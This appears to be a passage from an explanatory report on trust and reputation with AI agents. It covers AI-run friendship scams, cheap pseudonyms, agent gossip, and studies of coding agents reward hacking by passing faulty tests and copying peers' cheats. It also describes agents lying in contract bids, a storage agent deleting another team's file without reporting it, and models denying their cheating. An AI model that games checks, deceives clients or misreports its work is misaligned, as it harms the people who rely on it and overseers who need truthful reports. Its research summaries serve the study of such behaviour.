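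Checking takes more work. At two minutes per claim, checking all 37 claims in one of the AI's political conversations would take 74 minutes, about five times as long as the conversation. A video call used to be a quick way to check a new acquaintance, but at least three-quarters of the insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described scammers using AI-generated faces or voices, including in brief calls. Meeting in person is a better check, but few people could do it with every stranger who writes to them.

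The final stage of the scam still takes scarce human skill. All 145 insiders said senior specialists handled it, and Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. If trust-building became almost free, operators could run more conversations than their specialists could finish, so theft would grow more slowly than the number of false friendships. Operators would probably send only the richest and most trusting victims to the specialists.

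Failed attempts, however, would drive fewer manipulators to quit than they do now, because manipulators would lose almost nothing by running an AI agent on someone who never pays. The law also puts little pressure on them to quit. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. Police can raid a compound full of workers, but they would find far less if a gang had replaced most of its workers with software.

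## Reputation and the spread of cheating among AI agents

Someone who sees through an AI posing as a friend can warn others. But scammers can replace an account name and photograph in minutes, so the warning is useful only if it identifies something they can't replace quickly.

### What an AI's reputation attaches to

When people gossip about a human cheat, the name, the face and the decision to cheat all belong to one person, but with an AI counterpart they can belong to different parties. For example, a shop's AI assistant might recommend a bad kettle because the shop told it to favour products that earn a commission. A customer who finds out could blame any of five things.

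| What gets the bad reputation | Whom or what the warning covers | How the shop could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Nothing, because it is over | Start another |
| The assistant's account | The same assistant next time | Rename the assistant |
| The AI model behind it | Every business that uses the model | Switch models |
| The model's developer | All of that developer's models | Switch developers |
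| The shop, as deployer | All of the shop's assistants | Trade under a new name |

Only the last of these affects the party that chose to take the commission, and adopting a new trading name usually takes more work than opening a new account. If the assistant had lied because of a flaw in its training, the model and its developer would deserve the bad reputation, since the same flaw could appear in every shop that used the model.

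People don't seem to sort blame this carefully. In the experiment described earlier, Manoli and colleagues found that one AI's deliberate sabotage lowered readers' opinion of AIs in general. Yet the same readers judged the guilty AI less harshly than other readers judged a human for the same act. The contrast between AIs and humans depends on how broad the group is. In a companion experiment with about 720 people, one bad chatbot assistant damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants about as much as one bad human assistant damaged that of human assistants.

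Manoli and colleagues also cite studies in which people blamed the firm that ran a service robot more than they blamed the robot. So people do place some blame on the deployer, at least when they know who that is.

If all AIs share one reputation, each deployer has little reason to protect it. Suppose there are 1,000 deployers of equal size, and one makes $10,000 from a fraud that costs the group $1 million in trade. That deployer bears only $1,000 of the loss, so it still profits from the fraud.

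### Why newcomers end up distrusted

A pseudonym is called cheap if its owner can easily replace it and leave the old record behind. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders and invented an illness and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy. When the group found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another. The paper also describes a group for parents of premature babies that discovered an impostor and began checking that members really were parents. The suspicion put some newcomers off.

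Friedman and Resnick explain this suspicion with a model in which players meet at random for single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who exploits a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. Players can see everything a partner has done under its current name, but nothing from earlier names. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everybody except those who have just cheated, and cheating brings no net gain. But a player who can change names freely can cheat for 2 points, take a new name and do it again.

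In theory, players could prevent this by all agreeing to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. But a single malicious player or typing error would then end cooperation for everybody.

A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate while established players exploit them. Cheating an established player gains 1 extra point. If the cheater then returns under a new name and meets another established player, they lose 1 point instead of gaining 1, and this 2-point difference is larger than the gain from cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation than this one.

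The drawback is that the dues also fall on honest newcomers. An established player and a newcomer get 1 point between them, when they could have had 2 if they both cooperated. If 10% of players are new in each round and all other pairs cooperate, the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.91. If 30% are new, it falls to 0.79.

Honest AI could therefore make this problem worse even if cheating did not increase. A business may start a new agent for each task, so more of the partners people meet would have no record. Those honest newcomers would also make it harder to justify turning every newcomer away, which would help the dishonest ones. Suppose a market has ten dishonest newcomers and ten honest ones. Half are cheats, so turning them all away is a reasonable precaution. If businesses add 80 new honest agents, only 10% of newcomers are cheats, and someone who turns them all away rejects nine honest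 partners for each cheat.

Fresh identities also weaken reputation directly. With the figures used earlier, helping brings a greater benefit than cheating only if people know more than 25% of the reputations they need. Suppose people would know half of their partners' records if everybody kept one identity. If 60% of partners use fresh identities, only 40% have a record, so people know 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of the reputations they need, which is too few to make helping worthwhile.

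Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that cheats change names no more often than anyone else. The condition depends on how often people recognise a cheat, and if every cheat takes a new name for each victim, people recognise none of them, even if honest partners always keep their names.

A good reputation can still be worth keeping when new names are free. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay buyer who, after a mix-up, was sent a cheque for more than the item's price and asked not to leave a negative comment. Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that the wish to be well thought of still influences people online, although pseudonyms let them soften the effects of a bad reputation. That wish probably restrains people less if they run a thousand accounts and could lose any one of them without noticing.

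### Gossip among AI agents

AI agents could in principle keep track of far more reputations than a person can remember, and pass them on with almost no effort. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared two public forums to see whether agents gossip without being told to. Moltbook is a site like Reddit where the account holders are AI agents, and PTT is a large bulletin board used by people in Taiwan. An AI model checked 1,500 random posts from each for gossip, defined as any evaluation of someone who was not part of the discussion.

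| | PTT (people) | Moltbook (AI agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts containing gossip | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Leaving out gossip about human celebrities | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Threads of gossip in which someone disagreed | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| Threads that stayed in agreement after an early reply agreed | 44.7% | 83.6% |

More than half of the Moltbook posts were automated messages about digital tokens. Without those posts, and again leaving out gossip about human celebrities, the agents' gossip rate was 5.3%, still well below people's. About two-thirds of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and about a fifth was about the humans who ran them.

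The lack of disagreement could matter more than the lack of gossip. On Moltbook the first opinion usually went unchallenged, so a smear against an honest agent could gather many supporters who hadn't checked it. The agents may also have had less to dispute, because they quoted or linked to evidence in 37% of their gossip about each other, compared with 9% of people's gossip on PTT about partners, friends and colleagues. But nearly all of that human gossip was about love lives, where few people have documents to show. Hua and colleagues corrected for the AI judge's mistakes in classifying replies, and people still disagreed in 1.5 to 3.6 times as large a share of threads as agents did.

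Simulations show that agents can use reputations to sustain cooperation. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system for groups of language-model agents. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and scores the partner from −1 to 1. It may also tell other agents about a good or bad encounter, and they update their own scores. Each agent then decides whether to keep dealing with that partner.

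Ren and colleagues tested the reputation system RepuNet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game. Agents exploited each other until cooperation collapsed when RepuNet was absent, but cooperation lasted when it was present, and agents with good reputations formed clusters that shut out the exploiters. Removing any one part of the system lowered cooperation. The agents preferred to pass on good news about others, which would help honest agents find each other but might leave newcomers without warning about a cheat.

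RepuNet stores each reputation under an agent's name and identification number, so it works only while agents keep the same name and number. Agents must also have a reason to value their reputations. In the simulations Wu reports, how much learning agents cooperated depended on how far news of their conduct travelled. However, the researchers had made a good reputation part of the reward that the agents learned to seek, and a dishonest deployer could leave it out.

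### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

Coding agents sometimes write software that passes an automatic check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent gets the benefit of accepted work without meeting the requirement attached to it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents learn reward hacking from each other.

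Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents that could not finish to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made its code produce the wrong answer instead of failing the test or reporting it. When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

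Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents never did. On the first of two problems, when the honest planted agents kept quiet, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. On the second problem, no other agent followed the planted cheater, and all 3,055 submissions kept to the rule.

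Cheating on the first problem had sources other than the planted cheater. Only six of the 191 agents that were free to choose, about 3%, were its neighbours, yet 11% cheated in the first round after its cheat appeared. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests that one reason is seeing honest teammates fail. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw no earlier work.

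The gap between 44% and 2% does not prove that the neighbours caused the cheating, because agents in a network influence each other in many ways. Smaller experiments provide better evidence because they varied only what an agent saw. In one, agents saw a record of their teammates' work with up to three cheats, all marked as accepted.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
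|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

(Luna cheated more here than when it worked alone, probably because telling agents that code is accepted once it passes the tests was itself enough to prompt cheating.)

This is positive frequency dependence, because cheating spreads faster as it becomes more common. Passing the test is worth the same however many others have cheated, but each new cheat gives more agents an example to copy. Suppose agents see six random neighbours in each round, and cheat 44% of the time if any of those neighbours cheated in the last round and 2% of the time otherwise. If 1% of agents cheat at the start, the share rises to 4%, 12%, 25% and 36% over the next four rounds and levels off at about 42%. In Frank's model, by contrast, a rise in cheating makes honest people more careful, which soon reverses the rise.

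Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning in the team's chat worked better if it came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12%, compared with 30% without them.

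The habit of cheating mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A person who takes a new name keeps their old habits, but restarting an AI agent can remove both its record and much of what it picked up from others. A bad record from one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in the next, unless the fault is in the model or its instructions.

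### Models that cannot be tempted, and models that need no temptation

How far cheating spreads also depends on which models the agents run on. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each a coding task with one faulty test. For example, a test might wrongly count 1900 as a leap year. A fourth agent, controlled by the researchers, said that it had cheated, said that it had reported its own faulty test, or said nothing. The researchers assigned these messages at random, which is hard to do with people because they choose their own friends.

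| Agents that cheated | Peer said nothing | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all seven models, the cheating peer raised the average cheating rate from 63% to 66%, and the honest peer lowered it to 56%. The effect was large for DeepSeek, but there was none for the models at either extreme. Most of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the wrong answer into their code before the peer sent its message, and none of them read it.

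Each agent had a different task, so it could not copy the peer's code as agents in Vaid's networks could. Instead, agents picked up the idea of cheating from the peer, along with its excuse that everyone did it. Of the agents that cheated after the peer's message, 14% called cheating normal in their own words, compared with 3% when the peer said nothing. Some described it as their team's usual practice, although they had only just joined.

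How common cheating is can therefore influence only agents that are still undecided. In a group of agents that never cheat, a planted cheat would not spread, and the agents might also report it. The two Claude models told the user about the peer's cheating in about nine out of ten reports, while each of the other models did so in at most one in five. Claude Opus 5.5 also resisted every accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model's resistance can depend on its version and the setting.

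Agents can also deceive because it wins them business. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts by describing their skills, prices and deadlines to a client that could not check the claims. Even when nobody had mentioned deception, agents told at least one falsehood in 84–94% of single-round bids. The researchers then let agents rewrite their own strategies after seeing the result of a bid. In the version that allowed deception, one model's success rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often.

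Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the agents revised their strategies only once, which is not enough to show that honest rivals could not recover. The client also chose solely on what the bidders said. Honest bidders would have had a better chance if the client could have checked whether each bidder had finished its last three jobs.

### Test results as a model's reputation

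A buyer can't watch an AI model for several years before trusting it, because developers replace their models every few months. Published tests could give a new model a record before anyone relies on it. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

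Gray Swan has run the cheating test on 20 models. The table combines some of its figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
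| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer learns more from knowing the exact model than from knowing the developer. The comparison gives developers a reason to improve their models because it makes public how often each one cheats. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them.

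But how often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute checked five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder reports that all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, although it cheated every time in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues. They gave the agents tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and told them that the team lead had criticised three earlier failures. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in that experiment or in Vaid's, but it cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test.

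The UK AI Security Institute treats its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating, so asking them would not have revealed all the missed cases.

A good score is also weak evidence of how a deployer will use a model. Cheating in these tests means breaking the rules of a task, and a model that never does so might still follow a shop's instruction to recommend the kettle with the highest commission. Customers often don't know which model they are talking to, and a fraudster can lie about it. Test records are therefore more useful to a business choosing a model than to a person who receives a friendly message from a stranger.

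### Making identities harder to replace

Charging for each new identity would discourage cheats from abandoning old ones. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee lets people trust newcomers but excludes anyone who would gain less than the fee by taking part. The fee also has to match what a cheat can earn. A $10 charge would not deter a fraudster who makes $1,000 before the account is banned, but it might keep out a teenager who wants to play chess.

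They propose instead a free identifier that nobody can replace. An organisation would issue each person exactly one for each area of online life, such as health forums or chess sites, and encryption would keep it separate from the person's real name. Someone with HIV could talk about it without colleagues finding out, but an impostor banned from one health forum could not join another unrecognised. Proof-of-personhood schemes similarly certify that each account belongs to a different human, without revealing who it is.

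Suppose such a scheme cut the share of partners with new identities from 60% to 20%. In the earlier example, people would effectively know 40% of the reputations they need, up from 20% and above the 25% required.

The certificate shows that a person obtained the account, but not that the person writes the messages. The holder could let an AI write them all, so the scheme limits how many accounts a deployer can run but doesn't keep AI out. A deployer who wanted a million accounts to pose as friends would need certificates from a million people. Criminals could buy or steal certificates, and a compound that holds 300 trafficked workers could take theirs.

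AI agents could carry their own lasting identifiers, linked to their deployers. Every new agent would then have its deployer's record, so honest new agents would no longer have to accept worse treatment until they had earned trust. A shop could not escape a bad reputation by renaming its assistant. As with bot labels, though, dishonest deployers could leave the identifier off and present their agents as people.

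Both kinds of identifier raise privacy problems. To stop anyone getting two certificates, the issuer has to recognise each applicant, perhaps from an identity document or a face or eye scan. Even if encryption hides what applicants do afterwards, they have to trust the issuer with this identifying information, and a government could press it for a list of applicants. Friedman and Resnick note that whistle-blowers and political dissidents benefit from anonymity, so these people may be especially reluctant to apply. If a personal shopping agent used one identifier everywhere, sellers could also combine records of its purchases into a profile of its owner. Using a separate identifier for each area would limit this.

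People without documents might be unable to get a certificate. Where most people had one, lacking one would look suspicious, and honest people who were unable or unwilling to apply would be treated as cheats.

An identifier that nobody can replace also makes mistakes permanent. If forums wrongly banned one honest member in a thousand, a scheme with 100 million users would lock out 100,000 innocent people, who today could just open new accounts. They would need a way to appeal, and reviewers would have to judge who was lying.
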